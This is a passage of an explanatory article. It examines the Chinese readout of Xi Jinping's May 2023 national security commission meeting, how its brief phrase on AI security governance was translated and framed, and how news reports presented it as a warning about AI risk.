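# Xi Jinping's May 2023 national security meeting and the headlines about AI risk

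## What was the meeting, and what does the official text say about AI?

On the afternoon of 30 May 2023, Xi Jinping chaired a closed meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the Chinese Communist Party body that coordinates security policy across the Party and the state. It was the commission's first meeting since the 20th Party Congress of October 2022, the leadership gathering the Party holds every five years. News outlets abroad soon reported that China, or Xi himself, had warned of the risks of artificial intelligence. One example is *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for increased national security measures*, an Associated Press story published by PBS.

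The only evidence for the claim from the meeting is one sentence in an official summary. That sentence lists five tasks for China's security officials, one of which is to improve the "security governance" of networks, data and AI. It includes nothing about what AI might do, or to whom.

### The commission

The Party announced the commission in November 2013, at a full meeting of its Central Committee. Joel Wuthnow (2022) told a US congressional panel in *Transforming China's National Security Architecture in the Xi Era* that only a few authoritative details had emerged since then. In January 2014 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership of about two dozen people, decided that the commission would deliberate on national security, coordinate decisions, and answer to the Politburo and its smaller Standing Committee. An earlier security group had met only when needed and had no permanent staff.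 The commission draws its staff from civilian and military agencies, and Party committees in provinces, cities and counties now have their own security commissions.

Xi has chaired the commission from the start. In 2023 his deputies were Li Qiang (the premier), Zhao Leji (the head of the national legislature) and Cai Qi (the head of the Party's General Office). The Party has never released the full membership, and the Asia Society, in *Security* (2024), calls the commission "opaque even by Beijing's standards". The Asia Society reports that the members probably include around half the Politburo and most of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

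Wuthnow describes the commission's meetings as regular, but few reach the news. When it met in April 2018, the commission appeared in state media for only the second time, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi Jinping claims progress on national security in meeting of secretive commission*. There was no footage, and only three attendees were publicly named. The meetings announced in 2014, 2018 and 2023 were each the first of a newly formed commission, which may be why they were made public.

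### The Chinese readout

Outsiders' knowledge of the May 2023 meeting comes from a readout, the official summary that the state news agency Xinhua issues after a closed meeting of Party leaders. Readouts are short and formulaic, and there are no public minutes to check this one against. The Chinese version is Xinhua's *习近平主持召开二十届中央国家安全委员会第一次会议强调 加快推进国家安全体系和能力现代化 以新安全格局保障新发展格局* (2023), which translates roughly as "Xi, chairing the first meeting of the 20th Central National Security Commission, stresses faster modernisation of the national security system and capabilities, and a new pattern of security to protect the new pattern of development."

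Xinhua credits words to Xi by name only in the first of the text's eight paragraphs. There he "stressed" that officials should carry out the spirit of the Party Congress, recognise how complex and grave the security situation is, and correctly grasp the major security problems. The rest of the passage repeats the headline and adds a call to "break new ground". The passage does not mention AI or any other technology.

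The readout then has a line on the three deputies and four paragraphs that each open with 会议指出 ("the meeting pointed out") or 会议强调 ("the meeting stressed"). The first praises the commission's record and its loyalty to the overall national security concept, Xi's doctrine that security covers nearly every field of policy. The second, the gloomiest, says that China's security problems have become markedly more complex and difficult, and that officials should be ready for the "dangerous storms" that foreign reporters would quote. The third is about shaping a favourable environment abroad and new methods of security work, including real-time monitoring. The fourth is the task list, which includes AI. The readout ends with the documents the commission adopted and a note that its members attended, with the heads of relevant Party and state departments sitting in.

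Technology comes up twice in the official text before AI does, both times as a tool. The phrase is 科技赋能, "empowerment through technology", and the point is that security officials should use technology more.

The formula "the meeting stressed" doesn't name a speaker. The words might condense Xi's speech, other people's reports, or a text that officials had agreed beforehand. Xinhua did not credit them to Xi, and the Party's own editors have kept that distinction. In December 2023 Jishou University Zhangjiajie College's *党委理论学习中心组学习资料* (2023), a reader for Party study, reprinted a long collection of Xi's remarks on national security from that year, taken from the Party's study app. For 30 May, it includes only the opening passage of the readout. Lanzhou University's *兰州大学校院两级党组织理论学习中心组学习参考* (2025), a similar reader, also includes only that passage.

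The Lanzhou collection also shows that the division is not automatic, since its editors credit Xi with the whole task list from the commission's April 2018 meeting. In 2023, Xinhua's writers chose the impersonal formula for the sentence that mentions AI, but their reason is unknown. State media do report AI risk as Xi's own subject on other occasions, as in the summary of an April 2025 Politburo session translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

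It is accurate to write that Xi's commission called for better AI security governance, while "Xi said" goes slightly beyond the record. But it would be a mistake to make too much of the difference, because Xi chaired the meeting and it is hard to imagine officials publishing, in the name of his own commission, a task he disagreed with. Chinese journalists don't always keep the two apart either. Caixin's *Xi Calls China's National Security Situation Complex and Grave* (2023), a brief that doesn't mention AI, has Xi himself remarking on the growing complexity of security problems, a remark the readout attributes to "the meeting".

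### The AI phrase

The sentence begins with a reminder that security work must carry out the decisions of the Party Congress. Then come the tasks:

1. safeguard political security, meaning the safety of Party rule and the socialist system;
2. raise the level of network, data and AI security governance;
3. speed up the building of a system that monitors national security risks and gives early warning;
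4. advance the rule of law in national security;
5. strengthen national security education.

It ends with 等方面工作, "and other areas of work", so the list is open.

The AI task in Chinese is 提升网络数据人工智能安全治理水平, or word for word, "raise network data artificial-intelligence security governance level". The word for security, *anquan* (安全), also means safety, and the surrounding words don't narrow down which dangers the drafters had in mind.

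The Chinese word for risk, 风险, occurs three times in the readout, always in the expression "national security risk" and never with AI. It appears in a passage on how officials should respond to such risks, in the early-warning task, and in the title of a document on early warning. The call for security governance of AI does imply some danger, but it implies the same about networks and data, which are in the same phrase. The sentence presupposes that AI needs managing without saying why, as a warning would have to.

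AI was new to the list in 2023. The 2018 list, as Lanzhou University reproduces it, has seven tasks. Political security comes first there too, and the list includes legal safeguards and public awareness of security, but not AI, data or networks.

The phrase can also be divided up in more than one way. Chinese separates the items of a list with a special comma (、). The readout uses it between the five tasks but not inside the AI task, where "network", "data" and "artificial intelligence" run together. Hebei Vocational College of Rail Transportation (2023) reprinted the readout under the same headline in a June bulletin, with the same unbroken string, so this isn't a slip in one copy. The drafters were probably already using the comma to separate the tasks and didn't want a list inside a list.

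The phrase could refer to three fields (networks, data and AI) or two (network data and AI). Xinhua's translators chose two, writing "internet data and artificial intelligence". So did Agence France-Presse, whose story in the Pakistani newspaper Business Recorder has "network data and artificial intelligence". The Azerbaijani site EDnews, citing the BBC, kept the ambiguity by writing "networked data artificial intelligence security".

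Xi's usage elsewhere suggests that network, data and AI are three separate items. He listed network security separately in February 2017 and again in February 2025, when he also listed AI security next to it. Both lists are in the Lanzhou University collection. In a July 2023 speech, given five weeks after the meeting and reprinted by Jishou University Zhangjiajie College, he mentioned data security by itself. This doesn't prove what the drafters meant in May 2023, but "network, data and AI" looks like the better translation. The choice makes little difference for AI, which on either reading is one item among others that need security governance.

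### The documents and the unpublished speech

The readout gives the titles of two documents the commission adopted. Both are "opinions" (意见), a common form of Party directive. One is on speeding up the national security risk monitoring and early warning system, and the other is on strengthening national security education in every respect. They match two of the five tasks, but neither title matches the AI task.

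The readout records only what the Party decided to make public, so what it leaves out is weak evidence that AI was a low priority. The phrase 等文件, which normally means "and other documents", follows the two titles, and one of those other documents could deal with AI. Xi's speech is also unpublished, apart from the few lines in the opening paragraph, so he may have talked about AI at length or not at all.

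### The English versions

Most foreign readers never saw the Chinese text. Xinhua's English version, *Xi urges accelerated efforts to modernize national security system, capacity* (2023), is much shorter. CGTN (2023), the state's English-language broadcaster, carried it under the same headline with a time stamp of 21:58 on the day of the meeting. In *National Security Commission meets; Politburo study session on education; US-China*, an issue of his newsletter on Chinese politics, Bishop (2023) called the Chinese original "longer and more interesting" and gave subscribers a full translation.

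Xinhua's English translation kept the distinction between Xi and "the meeting". The subject of its AI sentence is still "the meeting", so nobody working from the English had grounds to attribute the words to Xi. The translation was less faithful to the list of tasks. Xinhua's English editors dropped the rule of law and security education, and split the remaining tasks into two sentences. In one, the meeting asks officials to protect political security, meaning the survival of Party rule, and to improve the "security governance of internet data and artificial intelligence". The other covers the early-warning system. AI was part of one of five items in the original list, but in the English it shares a sentence only with political security.

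Smaller changes followed the same pattern. The document on security "education" became one on "public communication", and the words "and other documents" disappeared, which makes it seem that the commission adopted only two.

A second English account, Newsgd's *Xi highlights key national security tasks*, made a different selection. It kept education but left out political security, the first task in the Chinese text. It also kept the open-ended list of documents ("documents including a guideline").

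| Task in the Chinese sentence | Xinhua's English version | Newsgd |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | Present, in the same sentence as AI | Absent |
| Network, data and AI security governance | "internet data and artificial intelligence" | "internet data and artificial intelligence" |
| Risk monitoring and early warning | Present, in the next sentence | Present, in the same sentence as AI |
| Rule of law in national security | Absent | Absent |
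| National security education | Absent from the tasks | Present, in the same sentence as AI |

In the Newsgd account, "national security risks" and AI appear in the same sentence. The monitoring and early-warning systems are for those risks, and AI is the next item listed. A hurried reader could easily connect the two, though neither English text contains the phrase "AI risk" or an equivalent.

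## What does "AI security" mean in Xi's idea of national security?

The readout does not define AI security, but it uses the vocabulary of Xi's overall national security concept. In that context, calling a technology a security matter is less dramatic than it sounds in English.

### The overall national security concept

Xi proposed the concept on 15 April 2014, at the commission's first meeting. The first word of its Chinese name, 总体, is translated as "overall", "comprehensive" or "holistic", and the concept is meant to be broad. *China's National Security in the New Era*, a Chinese government white paper from May 2025, lists twenty fields of security, including the armed forces, the economy, culture, food, the deep sea and the polar regions. The last two on the list are AI and data. The list can grow, since the scope "adjusts dynamically as the country develops".

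The list also includes food and the polar regions, so AI's place on it is weak evidence that the Party is alarmed about AI. Listing a field means that the Party wants officials to watch it for anything that could threaten the state.

Political security outranks the other fields. Sheena Chestnut Greitens (2023), in *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, calls it "essentially regime security". It includes the authority of the Central Committee with Xi at its core. The white paper tells officials to approach every other field from this standpoint and to "prevent nonpolitical risks from evolving into political threats". For instance, bad medical advice from a chatbot harms the people who follow it, but it becomes a political security problem if it leads to protests. A chatbot that spreads stories about corrupt leaders is also a political security problem.

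Greitens also describes the concept as highly preventive. Xi has long praised the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method of getting local people to look out for disputes and settle them before they spread, and the early-warning systems in the May 2023 readout reflect the same approach. Officials who think this way will list a field as a security task before anything has gone wrong in it, so they may have added AI as a precaution, without a particular disaster in mind.

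The readout's headline also pairs security with development. Greitens finds that the Party has gradually moved away from putting growth first. Its leaders now treat security and development as equally important and call security the "prerequisite" for development. In March 2023 Xi told the national legislature that security was the foundation of development.

The white paper also treats a lack of development as a security threat, in the line 不发展是最大的不安全 ("not developing is the greatest insecurity"). In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Matt Sheehan (2024) reports that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often quote a version of this line when they discuss AI, because the country's leaders are at least as worried about falling further behind the United States as about safety. A Chinese official who worries about AI and national security may well be worried that China has too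 little AI.

### Safety or security

In the white paper, the word *anquan* covers political security and cybersecurity, but also food safety and the prevention of accidents at work. A translator into English has to choose between "safety" and "security".

The choice matters more for AI than for most subjects because each English phrase already has its own meaning. "AI safety" suggests harm from the systems themselves, especially the fear that advanced AI could escape human control, while "AI security" suggests hackers, spies and hostile states. The Chinese phrase is compatible with both, but Xinhua's translators wrote "security governance", which points readers towards cyberattacks. "Safety governance" would have made many English readers think of rogue machines.

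Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, warns that the word often blurs extreme risks into a much wider set of concerns, "from the cybersecurity of AI models to content security for sensitive political topics". He writes "safety/security" where the context doesn't settle which is meant. The May 2023 phrase is nearly that ambiguous, but its context favours "security" because the body that met was a national security commission, the task listed before it was political security, and the same phrase included networks and data.

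The government's English text of the 2025 white paper uses "safety and security" for *anquan* when the subject is AI or nuclear power, and "biosafety and biosecurity" when it is biology. The Chinese heading of the AI passage is clearer than the 2023 readout because it separates networks, data and AI with list commas. This supports reading the 2023 phrase as three fields rather than two, although the white paper was written two years later.

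### What was new in 2023

Networks and data were already on the Party's list of security fields when the commission met. *Hold High the Great Banner of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics* (Xi, 2022), Xi's report to the 20th Party Congress, called for stronger safeguards in ten fields: the economy, major infrastructure, finance, networks, data, biology, resources, nuclear matters, space and the sea. The list was open-ended but did not name AI. The report mentioned AI in its section on industry, as one of several new engines of growth, along with biotechnology and new energy.

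Seven months later, the commission said that AI, networks and data needed security governance. This was new, because the eleven fields Xi had listed at the 2014 meeting included information and nuclear security but not data or AI.

The Party had connected AI with *anquan* before May 2023. According to Sheehan, senior leaders had for years used the slogan that AI must be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable". In May 2023, AI newly appeared among the commission's published tasks, alongside two much better defined fields. A year later, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed China's main security laws in *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook* (2024), an essay for the Party journal *Qiushi*. The list included a Cybersecurity Law and a Data Security Law, but no law on AI.

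Greitens, writing three months after the meeting, saw mostly continuity in it. She identified four areas where China's security policy was changing: the balance between security and development, counter-espionage, national security education, and the use of foreign policy to protect the regime. She did not include AI among them and mentioned it once, in a sentence summarising the readout.

Her essay does give a reason to take such short phrases seriously. She noticed that early warning and security education, which Xi had mentioned briefly in his Party Congress report, became the subjects of formal documents at the May meeting. She concluded that Xi's remarks on security are "not merely rhetorical framing" but a roadmap for policy. If she is right, officials would have read the AI phrase as an instruction. But her evidence comes from the two topics on which the commission announced documents,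 and it announced none on AI. The work that regulators already had under way is a better guide to what the instruction meant in practice.

### The draft rules of April 2023

On 11 April 2023, seven weeks before the meeting, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's main internet regulator) published draft measures on generative AI for public comment. They were a response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. The regulator had finished rules on deepfakes five days before that release but soon decided they weren't enough.

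Article 4 of the draft required AI-generated content to reflect the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, patriotism and the rule of law. It banned content that subverts state power or calls for the overthrow of the socialist system, as well as terrorist propaganda, pornography and false information. The white paper treats state power and the political system as the core of political security, so AI security and political security overlapped a great deal in this draft.

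Companies also had to pass a security assessment and enter their algorithms in a government registry. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, traces both requirements to 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in a news or video feed. The registry was for algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of their other capabilities. Sheehan notes that the word for "security" in the assessment's name, *anquan*, could equally well be translated as "safety", but an English reader might not expect a "safety assessment" to be largely a check on politically sensitive content.

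The rules covered more than censorship. The 2021 rules limited price discrimination and protected delivery workers from dangerous schedules set by algorithms. The 2023 draft dealt with discrimination and personal data, and required both training data and output to be "true and accurate". Sheehan thought chatbots might never be able to meet that standard. He still describes information control as a central goal of all these rules. The draft did not address AI systems acting outside human control.

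That idea existed in Chinese policy at the time, but at a lower level. In September 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology had issued ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control at all times. Sheehan points out that this was non-binding guidance from a single ministry and didn't necessarily represent the views of the Party leadership.

The final measures appeared in July 2023. Sheehan calls them significantly less restrictive than the draft, though they kept the clause on socialist values. The commission's call for better AI governance can't have been the main reason for them, because the internet regulator had been working on them since before the meeting. The regulator is also separate from the commission, so its draft doesn't prove what Xi or his colleagues had in mind, but it does show what a Chinese company would have had to do in the name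 of AI security that spring.

### What officials put under the heading later

The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, published its own list of AI dangers on 16 November 2023 on WeChat, a social media platform where it had opened an account in August. In *China spy agency widens remit as well as reach*, Greitens told the South China Morning Post that the account might be a response to a revised espionage law and to the document on security education that the commission had approved in May. If so, the meeting helped bring about the AI article through its task on security education rather than its task on AI.

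The fullest English account of the article is Global Times' *Chinese authority warns AI may greatly alter national security landscape* (2023). The ministry described these dangers:

- theft of sensitive information on a large scale;
- cyberattacks that are easier to launch and harder to notice;
- "data poisoning", in which someone plants false data in the material used to train an AI system, for example to make self-driving cars crash or to sway public feeling;
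- damage to economic, social and even political security as AI replaces human labour;
- autonomous weapons that conceal who is behind an attack.

In nearly all of these, a person or a foreign state uses AI against China or tampers with AI systems. The exception is the replacement of workers, a danger that comes from AI working as intended. Even in the passage on autonomous weapons, the ministry worried that an attacker could use them to hide. It recommended clearer laws, more vigilant companies and international exchanges. It also wanted China to seize the initiative in AI development, so the pairing of development with security appears here too.

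Chen had made similar points under his own name. Liu reports in *From AI to data leaks, cyber dangers threaten China's infrastructure* that Chen wrote an article for the internet regulator's journal that year, warning of disinformation and AI-driven "cognitive warfare", meaning attempts to change what people think. His 2024 essay listed AI with biology and data as a "non-traditional" security risk, a category separate from political, economic, military and territorial security.

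Chen gave AI more space in April 2025, in another long essay for *Qiushi*, summarised in *AI Safety in China #20* (Concordia AI, 2025). AI was the only technology he named in a paragraph on technological change. He wrote that its development was "explosive", that advanced countries were maliciously trying to stop others from catching up, and that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilisation, the global balance of power and how societies are governed. He concluded that China needed better risk assessment to keep technology "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable".

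Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, takes the slogan as a sign that Chen was concerned about loss of control. Sheehan thought that leaders who used the same slogan in earlier years had in mind national security and China's sovereign control over AI, not the technical safety of the systems. His interpretation seems to fit Chen's essay better, given the complaint about foreign countries holding China back. The white paper uses almost the same words about supply chains, which are to be secure, reliable and "controllable" (可控), meaning that no foreign government can cut China off. Chen's remark about reshaping civilisation is a better sign that he was thinking on a larger scale than hacking and leaks, but it doesn't describe humans losing control of AI.

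The white paper appeared a month after Chen's essay. Its section on emerging fields begins by saying that innovation and "security governance" (安全治理, the term used in the 2023 readout) are out of balance. It says new technologies have outpaced the means of governing them and raised problems of security, social governance and ethics. This is probably the closest thing to an official explanation of the term, though it came two years later and covers more than AI. The government then says it has set up a system of AI regulation and assessment and improved safeguards covering people, technology, infrastructure and management. Elsewhere, the paper describes AI, quantum technology and biotechnology as a source of "unpredictable risks and challenges" that could reshape international security.

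Even Chinese specialists were unsure how to define the field. Li (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, wrote that research still lacked a useful framework for explaining how AI affects national security and what to do about it. Li works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank that is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security and houses a research centre on Xi's security concept. If people there were still looking for a framework in 2024, the drafters of the 2023 readout probably did not have a precise one.

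In February 2025, Lu Chuanying, a scholar of international relations at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, must become part of the national security agenda. His essay, which Concordia AI also summarises, appeared in *People's Tribune*, a journal run by the Party newspaper *People's Daily*. Lu divided the dangers into technical defects, misuse, and society's failure to respond adequately, and discussed automated cyberattacks and the use of AI in the command of nuclear weapons. He also suggested that China create a body to coordinate safety work, possibly modelled on the US AI Safety Institute.

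Lu had to make this argument in early 2025, which suggests that existential risk was not yet an accepted part of the category then, let alone in May 2023. But a Party journal printed it, and Xi's concept is broad enough to include the risk without a change of doctrine. Three months later, the government did not take up his proposal in the white paper's section on emerging fields, which mentions neither human extinction nor loss of control.

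## How did news reports turn one phrase into a warning about AI?

The headline about China warning of AI risks came from the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency whose stories other outlets reprint. AP revised its story at least twice on 31 May 2023, and the surviving copies differ in which quotes they include and the order they put them in.

### Three versions of the AP story

The earliest copy is The Independent's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures* (2023), time-stamped 06:23 in London, early afternoon in Beijing. The headline already uses "warns". The first sentence is a little softer, with the Party "highlighting the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence". The second paragraph accurately quotes Xinhua's English sentence on political security and AI, so readers could check the headline against it. LatestLY,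 an Indian news site, carried the same twelve paragraphs.

About sixteen hours later, PBS posted a version in which the Party "has warned of the risks". The new verb made little difference, since highlighting a risk and warning of it are nearly the same thing. Neither verb describes the readout well, because the readout mentions no particular danger from AI. Newsday (2023) has both wordings on one page because its editors ran the later text under a photo caption from the earlier version.

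The surrounding material changed more. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, had published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be given the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the eminent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AP included the statement from the start, but only in the ninth paragraph, as background on public worries about chatbots. AP then moved it up. A copy reposted by FIPA, a Canadian privacy group, seems from its wording to date from between the other two versions.

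| | Early version (The Independent) | Middle version (FIPA) | Late version (PBS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | Ninth of twelve paragraphs | Straight after the account of the meeting | Third paragraph |
| Quotation about AI's "potential risks" | Absent | Present | Present |
| China's warning of 2018 | Absent | Present | Present |
| "Dangerous storms" | Absent | Absent | Present |

The late version reported two warnings in its first three paragraphs, one from Beijing and one from American scientists and executives, and readers would naturally have assumed that both were about the same danger. AP wrote that the Party's statement "also followed" the American one. This is misleading about the meeting, though it may be true of the readout, which came out in the evening. San Francisco is fifteen hours behind China in summer, so 30 May began there at 3 p.m. Beijing time. The commission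 met that same afternoon, and its members were almost certainly not responding to the scientists.

AP's late version also describes the Party's worries better. Its second paragraph describes a tension between China's drive to lead in technology and concern about "possible social and political harms". Those harms are close to what Chinese regulators were trying to prevent that spring. Although the article is about a Chinese warning, it ends with two scholars, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, accusing China of a "blithe attitude toward technological risk".

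### A quotation from another meeting

One sentence in the middle and late versions seems to justify the headline, but nothing like it appears in the Chinese readout. AP reported, citing the official newspaper Beijing Youth Daily, that "the most recent party meeting" had reinforced the need to assess AI's potential risks and keep the technology safe, reliable and under control.

The wording is very close to something Xi said on 31 October 2018, when he chaired a Politburo study session on AI. At these sessions, top Party leaders hear an expert lecture and Xi gives his view of the subject. DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) gives the full Chinese account in English, and dbw.cn's *Xi stresses boosting healthy development of new-generation AI* (2018) reprints Xinhua's shorter English report.

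| AP, citing Beijing Youth Daily, May 2023 | DigiChina's translation, October 2018 | Xinhua's English report, October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| "assess the potential risks" | "strengthen the analysis and prevention of potential risks" | "risk analysis in AI development should be strengthened" |
| "take precautions" | ("prevention", in the phrase above) | "precautions stepped up" |
| "safeguard the people's interests and national security" | "safeguard the interests of the people and national security" | "secure the people's interests and national security" |
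| "ensure the safety, reliability and ability to control AI" | "ensure that AI is secure, reliable, and controllable" | "AI is safe, reliable and controllable" |

The ideas come in the same order each time. Chinese-language searches do not turn up the Beijing Youth Daily article itself, so the 2018 origin is an inference from the wording, though a strong one. Between the early and middle versions of its story, AP added both the quotation and a sentence saying that China had "warned as far back as 2018" of the need to regulate AI, so someone working on the story that day evidently had 2018 in mind.

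The most likely explanation is that Beijing Youth Daily quoted Xi's old remarks as background and a reporter mistook them for new ones. Xi could have repeated them in his unpublished speech, but it would be strange for the newspaper to print words from a closed meeting that Xinhua had left out. If this explanation is right, AP made a factual error, which is serious because no other Chinese statement about the meeting in its story mentions a risk from AI. However, AP's editors had written "warns" in the headline before they added the misplaced quotation, so the quotation didn't produce the headline.

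The 2018 speech was mostly about making China a leader in AI. Xi wanted Chinese scientists to lead in basic research and the country's key AI technologies to be "firmly grasped in our own hands". He listed uses for AI in medicine, transport, elder care, government and public security. The sentence on risks comes near the end, just before a call for research on AI's legal, ethical and social problems.

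The speech fits Sheehan's view that the slogan about safe and controllable AI was about national security and sovereign control. Xi mentioned national security in the same sentence and wanted China to depend less on foreigners. Gao Wen of Peking University, who lectured at the session, later came to worry about more extreme dangers. Sheehan reports that in 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper concluding that AI that could repeatedly improve itself would have catastrophic results without countermeasures. But that was three years after the session, and the published account of the session contains no such argument.

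AP's readers were unlikely to see the slogan this way. In the quotation, "controllable" became the "ability to control AI", and in the next paragraph AP described fears of AI "slipping out of control". Readers would conclude that the Party leadership had just voiced those fears.

### The "dangerous storms"

The French agency AFP took a different angle in *China's Xi, officials call for tighter controls over AI* (2023), which begins with Xi and other officials calling for more state oversight of AI "as part of work to counter 'dangerous storms'". The Guardian ran the story under a headline that linked state control of AI to the storms, which made AI look like the storm itself, or a large part of it.

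In Xinhua's Chinese text, the phrase about storms comes two paragraphs before the mention of AI, in a passage about national security in general. AP's late version puts the phrase two paragraphs after the sentence on AI, so it looks like a comment on AI.

Xi had also used the line seven months earlier, in his October 2022 report to the Party Congress. The official English text includes the same "high winds, choppy waters, and even dangerous storms" (Beijing Municipal Government, 2022). Xi had just listed many troubles, including the pandemic, a backlash against globalisation, a weak world economy, regional conflicts, corruption and foreign attempts to contain China, but not AI. The same passage does mention a new technological revolution, but as a source of "strategic opportunities".

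The South China Morning Post treated the line as economic news at the time, reporting it in a story about growth and self-reliance (Tang, *Xi Jinping says China must brace for ‘dangerous storms’*).

In that passage of the Congress report, Xi had asked the Party to prepare for worst-case scenarios. The commission's 2023 readout made one addition, 极限思维 ("extreme thinking"), which the news agencies translated as preparing for "extreme scenarios". A reporter could fairly have written that the leadership sounded more alarmed than in October. But the new term applies to security problems in general, and the readout doesn't connect it with AI.

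AFP also wrote that "Xi warned" of the growing complexity of security problems, making the same small error as Caixin by attributing the meeting's words to him. A Press Trust of India story, published in the Nagaland newspaper Eastern Mirror as *China facing more complex security challenges* (2023), went further. It said Xi warned "citizens" to prepare for the worst, but the readout addresses the people who work in national security.

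AFP gave better background than AP. It left out the extinction statement and described China's draft rules on generative AI, which called for security assessments and "core socialist values". Despite its opening sentence, the full story would have given readers a reasonable idea of what Chinese officials meant by AI security.

### How the claim grew

Other outlets then worked from the agencies' stories, and some of them went well beyond the originals.

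The Los Angeles Times ran AP's late version under a new headline, *China calls for stronger security measures to deal with risks from AI*. The headline presented the whole security programme as a response to AI, although four of the five tasks were about other things. The paper's editors cut the reference to storms but kept the sentence before it on "worst-case and extreme scenarios", which also seems to be about AI under that headline.

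Fox News put the worst-case scenario and the AI warning together in one headline. Its story attributed the line about storms to Xi personally and repeated the misplaced quotation. Fox also wrote that Party leaders "were reported as warning" of AI's risks. That report was AP's own summary of the meeting, so Fox was presenting AP's choice of verb as something Chinese leaders had said.

The clearest mistake came from LBC, a British radio station. Its *Chinese leader urges national security drive over artificial intelligence risks* (2023) is a Press Association story that closely follows AP's early version. According to the summary under the headline, Xi called for "a meeting of senior officials to tackle" the threat from AI. Xi had already chaired the meeting, and its subject was national security as a whole.

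A week after the meeting, the trade press article *China, the West's AI Adversary, Joins Call for AI Oversight* (Yao, 2023) linked the commission to the extinction statement itself. The line under its headline describes AI leaders signing another open letter on existential risk, followed by "This time, China joins them." But the Chinese government had not signed anything, and the readout doesn't mention the letter or existential risk.

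Some Chinese researchers did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, including Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University and Jianyi Zhang of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. But they signed as individuals, and Yao doesn't mention them. Her evidence that China joined in is the commission's meeting. Her article contradicts the line under its headline, since she writes that Xi's instructions were apparently meant for China's "sovereign security, rather than global safety". After the first few lines, the article gives a fairly sensible account of the meeting.

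### What the reporters got right

The original AP and AFP headlines are more defensible than these retellings. The commission's phrase does imply some danger, so the headlines' main fault is overstating it with the word "warns."

Editors also had good reason to pick out AI, because it was new to the commission's published task list and so more newsworthy than another call to protect political security. Xinhua's shortened English version made AI look more prominent in the meeting than the Chinese readout did.

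AFP's "tighter controls" is a fair paraphrase, and the Guardian's "state control" is defensible, because the draft rules on generative AI had already been published and anyone would have expected better security governance to mean more state control. The Guardian's headline went wrong by linking that control to "dangerous storms". The link is not exactly false, since all five tasks were presumably part of preparing for hard times, but it would have been just as accurate to write that Xi wanted more security education to counter the storms.

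AP's phrase "the risks posed by advances in artificial intelligence" is harder to defend than "warns". It suggests the Party was worried about AI becoming more capable, the fear behind the extinction statement. The readout doesn't mention advances in AI, and the draft rules of that spring were mostly about what chatbots might write.

Most of the stories also quoted the AI sentence correctly, usually within the first few paragraphs. The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) used AP's late text, including the misplaced quotation, but had a calmer headline about balancing progress and protection. It also had an accurate paraphrase of the sentence on political security and AI below the headline.

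Other newsrooms didn't treat the meeting as an AI story. CNN's report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Xi Jinping tells China’s national security chiefs to prepare for ‘worst case’*, was about worst-case scenarios, a struggling economy and a hostile world. The Press Trust of India led with the complexity of China's security problems and tensions with the United States and the European Union. Both reports matched the emphasis of the Chinese text more closely than the AI headlines did.

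## Have China's leaders since voiced the fear that the headlines described?

Xi has since said something close to what the headlines attributed to him, but only in July 2026, three years after the meeting. He told a conference in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control and called for better measures to "forestall loss of control". The leadership's earlier statements were shorter, and most described the danger nearly as vaguely as the commission had.

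| Occasion | Whose words | Wording on AI risk | Place in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | The Politburo | Guard against risks | Last clause of one sentence on AI |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | The foreign ministry, after Xi announced it | AI should always remain under human control | One of several duties for developers |
| Third Plenum, July 2024 | The Central Committee | Set up oversight of AI safety | End of a paragraph on public safety |
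| Politburo study session, April 2025 | Xi | Unprecedented risks; early warning and emergency response | After a longer passage on technology and industry |
| Politburo study session, January 2026 | Xi | Loss of control | In a discussion of future technologies in general |
| World AI Conference, July 2026 | Xi | "always under human control"; later, "forestall loss of control" | Human control in the second of four main points; loss of control near the end |

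### Early statements, at home and abroad

On 28 April 2023, a month before the commission met, the Politburo held a regular review of the economy. One line of the resulting document called on officials to develop general AI, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, can mean a future system that matches people at most intellectual work, but five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo may simply have meant chatbots and similar software. It didn't specify the risks, but it did connect the word "risk" with AI, which the commission did not do in May. The April document, though mostly about growth, was therefore better evidence that China's leaders were worried about AI.

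Chinese officials spoke to foreigners about human control of AI before Party leaders spoke about it at home. On 18 July 2023, seven weeks after the commission's meeting, Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that fears superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, includes his remarks in its list *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Zhang came much closer to voicing the fear in the headlines than the commission had, but an ambassador ranks well below the Party leadership.

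Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in his Belt and Road investment programme. The initiative's line about human control is in a passage on what developers should do, which also covers making their systems easier to explain and predict. The foreign ministry also objected to technological monopolies and to the use of AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries. Human control was one of many concerns, and some of the others were implicit complaints about the United States.

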